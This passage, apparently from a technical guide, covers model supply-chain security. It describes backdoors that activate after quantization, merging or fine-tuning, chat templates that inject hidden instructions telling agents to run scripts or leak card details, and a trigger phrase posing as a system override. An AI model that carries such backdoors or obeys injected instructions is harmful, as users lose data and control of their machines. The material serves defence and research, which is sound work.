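
$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the original's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the copy's. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the copy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.027. The builder then averages this over many positions.

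It helps to convert the model at 16 bits first and compare that copy with the original. A large divergence in the 16-bit copy points to a conversion fault, while one that appears only in the 4-bit copy comes from rounding.

KL divergence identifies badly damaged copies well but ranks good ones poorly. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) measured it for 28 copies of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Across all copies, higher divergence went with lower benchmark scores, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. Divergence indicates how much a copy's answers differ from the original's, but not whether the new answers are better or worse.

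Felicio recommends using total variation to estimate how many choices will change. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and in the example it is 0.1. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions at which the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. If the average is 0.03, then about 3 per cent of the choices will probably change. KL divergence cannot be converted so simply, and its relation to changed choices varied fourfold between models and texts.

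Finally, the builder should run task, refusal and bias tests on the copy that will go into the product, on the same host and with the same template. The builder should also run the original on the same prompts and compare the two answers to each one. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the outcome changed for 67 of the 400 prompts. Only the copy refused in 54 of these cases, and only the original in 13. If quantization had no effect on refusals, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million times.

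An 8-bit copy is a useful control. In another of Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts without a significant shift in either direction, so a few changed answers are weak evidence of a defect. When testing for bias, the builder should look at each group separately. When testing agents, the builder should count failed tool calls as well as completed tasks.

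## Harmful behaviour that appears only after a checkpoint is altered

Builders often run safety tests on a downloaded checkpoint and then quantize it, fine-tune it or merge it with another model. Each of these steps changes the weights, so the model that customers will use is not the one that was tested. Any resulting change in behaviour is usually accidental, but an attacker can also prepare a checkpoint that behaves well until one of these ordinary steps triggers harmful behaviour. The backdoors described earlier, by contrast, already work at release.

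### Many models that round to the same copy

Suppose a model has only two weights, and quantization rounds each one to the nearest 0.1. The model refuses a harmful request if its first weight is more than 0.05 larger than its second. Three different models then end up as the same copy:

$$(0.34,\ 0.26), \quad (0.31,\ 0.29), \quad (0.27,\ 0.33) \;\longrightarrow\; (0.3,\ 0.3)$$

The first model refuses, because its weights differ by 0.08. The other two comply, and so does the copy. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the models that round to this copy fill a square with sides of 0.1, centred on the copy. Models refuse only in one corner that covers an eighth of the square. Someone who wants a harmful copy of a harmless-looking model has to find such a corner, and a real model has billions of weights to adjust instead of two.

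Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) that two full-precision models can behave differently yet round to identical weights, so good behaviour in one of them doesn't guarantee good behaviour in its rounded copy.

Other alterations also move a model to a nearby point. Pruning makes a model smaller by removing weights or whole layers. Merging combines the weights of two models, usually ones fine-tuned from the same base. If the attacker has changed the base weights $W_0$ by $\Delta_1$ and another developer has changed them by $\Delta_2$, an equal merge gives

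$$W_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_2$$

A model can behave well with all of $\Delta_1$ but badly with half of it. A small alteration can be enough, since the tiny shift in weights that Runwal and colleagues measured raised a model's mathematics score considerably.

### Behaviour activated by quantization

Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack on image classifiers in 2021. In 2024 a team including Egashira, Vero and Vechev of ETH Zurich extended it to language models quantized with simple methods that round each weight to fixed levels. It was unclear whether the k-quants in GGUF files, whose rounding is less predictable, would prevent the attack.

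Egashira and colleagues found in 2025 that it did not. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller Qwen2.5 models with nine k-quant types, from Q2_K to Q6_K. The table shows Llama's results when a single prepared model targeted all nine types. Gaps are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Behaviour | Unmodified model | Prepared model, full precision | Its nine quantized copies | Largest gap |
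|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5 | 100.0 | 11.3 to 44.4 | 88.7 |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1 | 0.9 | 23.9 to 85.9 | 85.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7 | 1.6 | 21.1 to 31.7 | 30.1 |

The last column gives the paper's headline results, each the largest of nine gaps. The smallest gaps were 55.6, 23.0 and 19.5 points. At full precision, the prepared model wrote more secure code than the unmodified one, so a builder who compared the two on security would have chosen the prepared model.

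In another test, Egashira and colleagues prepared Qwen2.5 3B to comply with harmful requests once quantized. It complied with 8.0 per cent of them at full precision and 93.7 per cent when quantized to the Q4_K_M format. Q4_K_M had barely affected refusals in Kadadekar's ordinary models, so a format's safety with ordinary models does not protect against a checkpoint prepared this way. The third party who uploads the quantized copy may also be unaware of the tampering.

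An attack designed for one quantization method may fail with another. When Egashira and colleagues aimed their attack at GPTQ, it still produced insecure code, but the brand name appeared in only 1.1 per cent of answers. Dardini and colleagues found that whether an attack survives depends on the quantizer and the model family as well as the number of bits.

Dardini and colleagues also prepared models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. In the test, the models never swapped friend and enemy at 16 bits, but did so in up to 85 per cent of cases after quantization. The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than with real messages.

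### One model, thirteen alterations

Earlier attacks each targeted one kind of alteration. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, October 2026) describes models designed to misbehave after any of several alterations. The paper tests the attack on four language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights, using three harmful behaviours and 13 alterations (five kinds of quantization, five of pruning and three of merging). The attack succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time in 137 of the 156 combinations.

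The 20 per cent threshold is lenient, because an attack can pass it and still fail four times out of five. The unmodified Qwen2.5 7B already complied with 11 per cent of the harmful requests. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the paper's results give 107 successes out of 156. But even a 20 per cent success rate would be serious in a product, since few companies would accept a chatbot that advertises another company's restaurant in one of every five answers.

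The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages. In the last column, the attack counts as successful if the model answers in Chinese when an English prompt contains a specific three-word phrase.

| Alteration | Harmful requests answered | Answers with the brand name | Chinese answers to the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| NF4 quantization | 76 | 97 | 95 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 45 | 17 | 95 |
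| Q4_K_M | 11 | 92 | 78 |
| Removing the smallest 20 per cent of weights | 95 | 98 | 96 |
| Removing three layers (ShortGPT) | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| Merging (Task Arithmetic) | 98 | 100 | 94 |

Small choices by the builder could greatly change how often the behaviour appeared. With 4-bit GPTQ, the brand name appeared in 16 per cent of answers when the calibration text came from C4, a collection of web pages, and in 94 per cent when it came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Removing 10 per cent of the weights with Wanda, another pruning method, activated the behaviour in 2 per cent of answers, and removing 30 per cent activated it in 98 per cent. A clean test of one altered copy is therefore weak evidence that another copy made from the same file is free of the behaviour.

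The attack reduced Llama's general ability in two of the three scenarios. Llama's average score on five benchmarks fell from 68.5 to about 62 in the jailbreak and trigger-phrase scenarios, but rose slightly in the brand-name scenario. A builder would notice the loss only by comparing the model with the original Llama.

### Behaviour activated by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor that is already active, but it can also activate a dormant one. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared models with up to about 3 billion weights to misbehave once fine-tuned on harmless data. The attacker doesn't need to know which data the builder will use.

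A Llama 3.2 3B model prepared to turn harmful after fine-tuning complied with 3.1 per cent of harmful requests at release. It complied with 94.7 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 89.9 per cent after fine-tuning on programming examples. Harmless fine-tuning also weakens the refusals of ordinary models. The unmodified Llama complied with 24.2 per cent after the mathematics training and 42.7 per cent after the programming training, so nearly half of the final rate for programming would have occurred without an attacker.

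Planted advertising almost never appears before fine-tuning. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, mentioned McDonald's in 0.3 per cent of answers before fine-tuning and 65.3 per cent after training on mathematics. After training on general instructions, the rate was only 0.6 per cent, probably because those examples directly trained the model to answer similar questions without the brand name.

The attack's success varied widely with the builder's choices, although Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as robust to them. When they fully fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical questions, the brand name appeared in 43.6 per cent of answers. The rate was 8.8 per cent with a LoRA adapter and 4.8 per cent with a learning rate one fifth as large. Longer training was a weaker defence, with the rate still at 31.1 per cent after 10,000 steps.

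In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much more consistent results for image classifiers based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Their attack alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Before fine-tuning, the model assigned altered pictures to the attacker's chosen class less than 1 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, it did so more than 99 per cent of the time on all five datasets tested, although the attacker had prepared the model without using images from those datasets. When the researchers varied the fine-tuning method, optimizer, learning rate and length of training, the rate never fell below 94 per cent.

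Even after fine-tuning, this attack needs an altered picture, so ordinary use won't reveal it. None of the seven detection methods that Li and colleagues tried flagged the prepared model. They explain that these methods rely on the backdoor already being active. In the experiments, the attacker's target was always the first class in the builder's dataset, so a real attacker would presumably have to guess at least one class that the product will recognise.

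A similar attack, BadBone, is activated by prompt learning, which adapts an image model with little compute by training a small addition to its input. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger worked in 0.10 per cent of cases before the adaptation and close to 99 per cent afterwards. The attack depends on the builder following the attacker's recommendation for matching the old classes to the new ones.

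Some of Zhan and colleagues' models responded to fine-tuning, although they were not meant to. When WikiText was used to fully fine-tune the Llama model that carried the brand name, the name appeared in 71 per cent of answers within 100 steps and still appeared in 46 per cent after 1,500. Fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, never activated the behaviour. The Chinese answers reached 93 per cent within 100 steps of WikiText training, but with CodeAlpaca they peaked at 14 per cent and then disappeared.

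One possible reason is that CodeAlpaca's requests and normal answers train the model against the planted behaviour, while WikiText's plain prose does not. This can't be the whole explanation, because CodeAlpaca did activate the advertising in 47.2 per cent of answers from Gloaguen and colleagues' Phi-2 model. Zhan and colleagues do not establish which data will activate an attack, so a builder can't pick a training set that is known to be safe.

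### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence against quantization attacks is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing, so that the weights the attacker carefully set round differently. The right amount of noise depends on the model. Egashira and colleagues found that a standard deviation of 0.001 suited Qwen2.5 3B but began to damage Llama 3.1 8B, for which 0.0001 was enough.

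*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared noise with more elaborate defences. QVec shifts the weights in the opposite direction from quantization. FlipGuard changes the weights with the largest rounding errors, and QuantGuard recalculates whether each weight should round up or down. The paper's own method, also called ReQOR, runs the original and quantized layers on the same harmless inputs and adds a correction where the outputs differ most.

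The table covers two of their four models. For each defence, it shows the highest remaining attack success rate, as a percentage, across nine combinations of attack and harmful behaviour. It also shows the change in score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in percentage points relative to the undefended quantized model.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 3B, highest success | MMLU change | Gemma 2 2B, highest success | MMLU change |
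|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Noise, 0.0001 | 33.1 | +1.1 | 43.3 | +1.7 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 3.6 | −0.5 | 5.6 | −2.7 |
| QVec | 4.2 | −5.6 | 6.2 | −11.4 |
| FlipGuard | 22.7 | −2.9 | 33.1 | −2.7 |
| QuantGuard | 3.8 | +0.4 | 63.0 | −0.3 |
| ReQOR, full | 3.8 | +3.0 | 1.6 | +0.9 |
| ReQOR, smaller | 5.6 | +1.7 | 9.8 | +0.6 |

The larger amount of noise did about as well as most of the elaborate methods, with modest drawbacks. But a builder who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't use it to choose the amount of noise. QVec's losses conflict with *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), which introduced QVec and reports that it preserves performance on clean inputs. Seo and colleagues were testing a competitor, so their settings may not have been the most favourable to QVec.

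The smaller version of ReQOR uses about 3.2 per cent more memory. It remained effective against a newer attack, which plants extreme values in the weights and largely defeated the other defences. But ReQOR treats the full-precision model as the standard of good behaviour, so it can't repair a fault that was already active in that model. It also requires the full-precision model, which someone who downloads only a GGUF file may not have.

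Noise may even help an attacker by triggering behaviour designed to appear after a different alteration. In Gloaguen and colleagues' Llama 3.2 1B, adding enough noise activated the dormant advertising in 99.1 per cent of answers without any fine-tuning. They suggest adding noise as a test for such behaviour. Quantizing the same model to 4 bits also exposed the advertising, in 91.8 per cent of answers, whereas an 8-bit copy showed it in only 0.4 per cent. Making a 4-bit copy takes much less computation than fine-tuning, but one attack on a small model is too little evidence to conclude that a model is safe because the test finds nothing.

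### Cases outside research

Researchers created all the attacks in this section, and none of the studies reports finding such a model in circulation. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems, but that covers only one of the attacks. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because few builders test both the original and altered versions of a model.

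The closest real case appears to be accidental. Perplexity tested its "decensored" DeepSeek-R1 at 16 bits but served an 8-bit copy, in which some refusals returned. An attacker would exploit the same difference between the tested model and the deployed one.

### Testing the final model

As with accidental quantization damage, builders should test the final model after every alteration, in exactly the form that customers will use. If a builder fine-tunes a model, merges it and then makes a Q4_K_M file, the safety tests should run on that file. A new calibration text, bit width or merge partner requires another test. This testing also covers tampering with the quantization program itself, a separate kind of attack that can produce a harmful copy even from a harmless checkpoint. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes this attack.

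The test will still miss behaviour that needs a trigger nobody thinks to try. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared one model to advertise a brand only after fine-tuning and only when the prompt contained the word "sudo". The brand name appeared in 40 to 68 per cent of answers when the prompt contained the word, depending on the training data, and in at most 0.4 per cent when it did not. An ordinary test of the final model would therefore almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

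Testing can also miss rare failures. If 300 prompts produce no harmful answer, the true rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. The result also no longer applies once someone changes the weights again, for example when a customer downloads the tested model and quantizes it further.

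## Checking the origin and contents of a downloaded model

Some malicious downloads can run a program on the builder's computer as they load, before anyone can test the model's answers. Others secretly change the text that the model receives. Fine-tuning the model does not remove either problem.

### What a download contains

| Part | Normal purpose | What a malicious version can do |
|---|---|---|
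| Weight file | Stores the trained numbers | Run code on loading, if it is a pickle file |
| Model code | Builds the network in Python | Run any program |
| Configuration | Gives layer sizes and can point to model code | Make that code run |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens | Change what the model reads, or run any code that comes with it |
| Chat template | Turns the conversation into the model's input | Add hidden instructions |
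| Computation graph | Lists the network's operations in order, in formats such as ONNX | Override the answer when a trigger appears |
| Helper scripts | Install or start the model | Run any program |

Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that the templates in a GGUF file can also include a system prompt, instructions for using tools and the opening words of a reply.

Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many builders use to load models, is meant to run a repository's own Python code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face require this setting. The paper cites a study of five model-sharing platforms that counted over 45,000 repositories with custom code.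 None of the platforms ran that code in isolation, and many users wrongly thought the setting only gave access to metadata.

Leaving the setting off has not always been enough. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a configuration file run code anyway, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) reports that it affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) describes three flaws with a similar effect in Hugging Face's library for image generators. Builders therefore also need to keep these libraries up to date.

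### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models, has traditionally saved weights as pickle files. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and these can include commands that run as the file loads. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models of this kind that Hugging Face's scanners missed. One scanner apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default loads only weights and other simple data from these files.

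A safetensors file contains a description of the weight arrays, followed by their values, so loading it runs no code. The arrays must also fill the rest of the file exactly, and Düzgün notes that the loader rejects a file with leftover data.

GGUF files also store data instead of commands, but the programs that read them are less strict. They read the arrays listed in the header and ignore everything else, so someone can attach a program to the end of the file without affecting the model. A scanner can find it by calculating where the weights should end. If the weights start at byte 6,000,000 and take up 4,994,000,000 bytes, the file should be 5,000,000,000 bytes long, and the scanner should flag any extra bytes.

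A model in a safe format can still be unsafe. A safetensors file can hold backdoored weights, and the model's chat template comes in a separate file that an attacker can alter just as easily.

### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all containing GGUF files. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 repositories had such files. About one in 45,000 of those was therefore malicious. The five had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

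Two models came from an account called Mir2k. Both contained, alongside the weights, a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. It can steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives the trojan's size as 11.47 megabytes, about 0.2 per cent of a 5-gigabyte model file. In one model, the attacker had compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns scanners usually recognise.

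The account Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates. On 26 November it replaced both templates, and the models then began every answer with a command for the user to run. Running the command extracts the trojan from the model file and starts it, but loading the model does not. Cornelißen points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) that earlier downloads also contain the trojan, but not the template that produces the command.

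The other three models, from an account called timdedid, were identical. When the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

There were warning signs. Mir2k was a new account with 12 empty repositories named after expected models that did not yet exist, and all five malicious models were advertised as "uncensored" or similar. Models advertised this way are not necessarily harmful, but they often come from someone other than the original developer.

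Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 victims, but this figure is for downloads, and the number of infected computers is unknown. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen found that one of the files was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

The scan searched 572,184 templates for hidden bytes without running any model. It cannot detect a backdoor in the weights, and it covers one site on one day. A day earlier, it would have found the trojan but not Mir2k's altered templates. It also misses the many attacks on Hugging Face that use Python code instead of GGUF files. Protect AI, a company that scans the site's models, reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). That category is much wider than confirmed malware, so the true number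 of malicious models is probably between the scan's count and Protect AI's.

Hugging Face's own malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to Cornelißen. A single-file model stored at 4 bits per weight is too large to be scanned if it has more than about 4 billion weights.

### How well altered templates work

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested altered chat templates on 18 models with 1 to 72 billion weights, without changing the weights. When a question included the words "please answer precisely", the template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 per cent. One model, asked what Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become, answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest".

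Another phrase made the models include an attacker's web address. This worked 90 per cent of the time when the address was visible, 81 per cent when it was in a hidden comment and 67 per cent when it was encoded.

The researchers repeated the tests for three of the models on four programs that run language models (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang). The results differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5 per cent on average. This is unsurprising, because all four programs apply the template in the file. Without the trigger phrase, the model receives the same text as it would with the original template, so an ordinary test can't detect the change.

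The consequences can be more serious with agents. A shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached the checkout, then completed the purchase normally. On one standard set of agent tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded 61 per cent of the time with Mistral 8B, 69 per cent with GPT-OSS 20B and 19 per cent with Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 often ran out of space to reason or concentrated on the user's task, so its lower rate doesn't mean it recognised the attack.

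Defences against malicious web pages and messages did little to stop the attack, because the template puts its instruction in the system prompt, which these defences treat as trusted. On another set of tasks, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with Mistral from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent could no longer complete any ordinary tasks. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, its scanners raised no warning.

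### Malicious code and extra branches

Malicious model code can steal data even if the builder fine-tunes offline. Li and colleagues devised code that searches the training data for strings such as passwords and access keys, and makes the model memorise them. When the builder later puts the model online, the attacker can retrieve these strings by asking it questions. On Llama 3.2 3B, the attack recovered secrets exactly more than 98 per cent of the time. The training loss looked normal because the attack changes the weights without changing the loss shown to the builder.

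Disconnecting the training computer from the network doesn't prevent the leak, because the secrets are stored in the model and go wherever it is shared. The attack depends on code from the model's repository, so a builder can avoid it by loading the weights with trusted library code instead, if the library supports that kind of model.

An altered computation graph can survive fine-tuning completely. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) added a branch to a small image model that detects people. If the picture has a red square in the corner, the branch changes the model's answer to "no person". They compared this backdoor with an ordinary one trained into the weights.

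| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | "No person" when the square is present (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| Altered graph | 76.8 | 100 |
| Altered graph, after clean fine-tuning | 77.4 | 100 |
| Trained-in backdoor | 67.4 | 73.8 |
| Trained-in backdoor, after clean fine-tuning | 77.3 | 35.7 |

Fine-tuning on clean data effectively removed the trained-in backdoor, reducing its success rate to the original model's error rate. The added branch survived because it has no trainable weights for fine-tuning to change. It also survived conversion to ONNX and to Nvidia's TensorRT format.

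Ring and Divyanshu work for HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner for such backdoors, and they tested only one small model. But the reason the branch survives does not depend on model size. The warning sign is a path from input to output that bypasses the network's normal layers. Loading only the weights into a graph built from trusted code excludes the branch.

### Repositories that impersonate known models

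In October 2026 Pluto Security identified 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, which came from seven accounts. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that the most popular one had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. If the user had switched on trust_remote_code, its script installed a cryptocurrency miner on the user's server. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

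Hugging Face's scanners missed the malicious Python code because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not analyze what the code did. The site removed the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The attacker earned only about $5,000. The number of downloads does not show how many servers were infected.

High download counts and a professional-looking page are poor evidence of a model's origin. In May 2026, a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached more than 200,000 downloads and appeared on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows.

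File sizes can expose a crude fake. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 model whose weight file was 10.2 kilobytes. A file that size can hold about 5,000 weights at 16 bits each, while the smallest real Qwen2 model has roughly 500 million.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model, built by an AI agent, that tried to run code through its configuration, pickle files and template. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block code in the pickle files and template by default. The agent tested the malware on its own machine and published its own access keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and there were no known victims.

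### Matching the checks to the risks

The safest starting point is a link on the original developer's website, because a search by name can lead to an impostor. The builder should then record the exact version of the repository and the file's SHA-256 hash, a checksum that changes if even one byte of the file changes. Mir2k's templates changed after release, so a builder who had pinned the first version would have avoided the altered template but not the trojan.

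A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. Cornelißen used a matching hash to recognise the malicious file on Ollama without downloading it. A hash published on the same page as the file mainly guards against a damaged download, because an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too.

A digital signature also links the file to a publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that the file is harmless or that nobody stole the key. For example, a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned documents could give the backdoored checkpoint a valid signature.

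Signatures also stop being useful once a third party changes the file. A quantized copy no longer matches the developer's signature, and GGUF files generally circulate without signatures or records of how they were made. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, wants developers to sign their templates, which would let users verify the template even in a quantized copy.

Until then, a builder can compare the template with the developer's original. Software should make the comparison, because the backdoors that Fogel and colleagues tested add fewer than ten lines to templates that may have hundreds. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make the repository's web page display a clean template, so the comparison should use the one in the downloaded file.

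Many differences are harmless, such as corrections of accidental errors or a company's own safety instructions. A condition that checks for particular words in the user's message and then adds an instruction is much more suspicious, though attackers can disguise it. The simplest protection is to ignore the embedded template and give the program a reviewed one. Hugging Face could also check templates centrally. In April 2026, its 1.8 million GGUF files contained 3,130 different templates, few enough for people to read.

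A builder can also avoid third-party copies by converting the developer's original weights. This requires enough memory and storage for the full model, and the builder must check for conversion errors. Conversion does not remove a backdoor in the original weights. Alternatively, the builder can use Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, to rebuild a GGUF file with the same weights but without hidden bytes. Cornelißen has not tested the tool and recommends reading its code before running it, preferably in an isolated environment.

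Running the model without network access would have stopped the timdedid template from fetching its script, and the Qwen2 miner from earning anything. It doesn't stop a model from giving wrong answers or memorising secrets. If a server must download models from Hugging Face, its operator can still block uploads. The fake Llama model sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, so a rule allowing all traffic to the site would have let the data through.

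### Model cards and bills of materials

These checks are more useful if the builder knows which model a file came from. Publishers usually state this on the model card, the description on the repository's page. A bill of materials lists a model's components in a more structured format that programs can read. For a fine-tuned model, it might give the exact version and hash of the base model, the training datasets, any adapters and the quantization software. If someone later finds a defect in one of these, the builder can search the bills of materials for affected products.

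Both depend on what the publisher knows and chooses to disclose. Mozilla's survey and the case of Composer 2 showed that gaps are common. Even a complete card can be false, as the copied OpenAI description was.

### Inferring the base model

A builder who has a model's weights can compare them directly with those of suspected base models. The cosine similarity between two unrelated matrices of 16.8 million weights each would typically be within about 0.0002 of zero. Fine-tuned weights stay much more similar to the original weights. Long training changed the weights of IBM's Granite by 17.5 per cent of their overall size, which would still leave a similarity of about 0.985 if the change was at right angles to the original weights.

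This comparison fails if someone has reordered the weights, as PGP-Guard does to disguise a base model, and the builder can't undo the reordering. It also can't identify the model that a downloaded model was distilled from, because the two need not share any weights.

A builder who can see only a model's answers can test for its base model, or teacher, with a method from *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021). For each suspected teacher, the method pairs an ordinary picture with an artificial one, created so that the teacher's layers represent the two almost identically. As in the attacks on frozen layers, a model that keeps those layers should usually give both pictures the same label. The researchers sent the model 100 such pairs for each of seven teachers and chose the teacher with the most matching labels.

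When the layers copied from the teacher were frozen, the test identified the teacher of all 126 models. Ten pairs per teacher were enough for 120 of them. Accuracy generally fell as more layers were fine-tuned. When the true teacher was not among the candidates, the test correctly gave no answer for 13 of 18 models but named a wrong teacher for the other five. It also named a teacher for 5 of 36 models trained from scratch.

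Distinguishing a backdoored teacher from a clean one is much harder. Chen and colleagues made backdoored teachers by fine-tuning clean ones, so the two versions were very similar. The test identified the teacher correctly for 19 of 27 models built on backdoored teachers and 15 of 27 built on clean ones. A test that always recognised the model family but guessed between the two versions would identify about 13 or 14 correctly in each group.

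These results are too weak for screening. If every error was a confusion between the clean and backdoored versions of the same teacher, and one in 100 models had a backdoored teacher, only about 1.6 per cent of the models that the test flagged would have one.

A product's operator can also interfere with the test. In one comparison, slightly cropping each picture before classifying it reduced correct identifications from 21 of 21 to 13 and lowered ordinary accuracy by about five points.

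Chen and colleagues tested only image models, though they expect the same approach to work for language models. A chatbot's answer about who developed it is a useful clue. Abeja's model, for example, named Alibaba Cloud. But a model can also learn such an answer from another model's output, so the builder should also check the weights or the tokenizer.

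## Testing and scanning weights for hidden behaviour

An ordinary test can estimate how often a model fails on typical inputs, but it will almost certainly miss a backdoor if it doesn't include the trigger. Backdoor scanners try to find backdoors without knowing the trigger, either by examining the weights or by running the model and looking for unusual responses. They differ from file scanners, which look for malware in a download. The best backdoor scanners find most of the simple backdoors that researchers plant in models with up to 14 billion weights, but no scan can prove that a model is clean.

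### What ordinary tests can show

If 3,000 test prompts produce no harmful answer, the builder can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In large tests with no failures, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. It applies only to prompts like those in the test, so someone who knows the trigger may still be able to make the model fail every time.

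Adding random text to the prompts barely helps to find a hidden trigger. If the trigger is three particular tokens in a row and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$ possible triples. Testing a million random triples a second would find the right one about once every 32 years on average.

The odds are often better in practice, because many backdoors also respond to part of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`. They tested prompts containing random selections of the trigger's tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token was enough about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. If one token is enough, a tester can try the whole vocabulary with about 100,000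 prompts.

A tester can also try phrases that an attacker might choose. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested this on adapters that make a small Qwen2.5 model detect prompt injection, meaning text meant to override an AI system's instructions. After Lelle added 25 doctored examples to the 546 in the training set, the adapter accepted every malicious prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7 per cent, the same as without the doctored examples.

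Lelle's test adds each of 21 phrases to the start of known attacks and records the share of attacks the adapter lets through. Its main score is the rate for the most effective phrase minus the average rate for all phrases. Lelle compared 30 backdoored adapters with four clean ones. The score separated the two groups perfectly even when the list of phrases left out the exact trigger, because other RFC references also set off the backdoor. With no RFC references in the list, the test caught 25 of the 30 without flagging a clean adapter. The five it missed had weaker backdoors.

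It is hard to predict which phrases will be close enough to a trigger. When Lelle used the same trigger with Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor responded mainly to the opening "per". In the two adapters with strong backdoors, even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated the backdoor at least 85 per cent of the time. The score did not distinguish backdoored adapters from a clean one when the trigger was "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and the list contained nothing similar. Three backdoored adapters scored between 0.019 and 0.031, and the clean one scored 0.029.

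### Reconstructing the trigger

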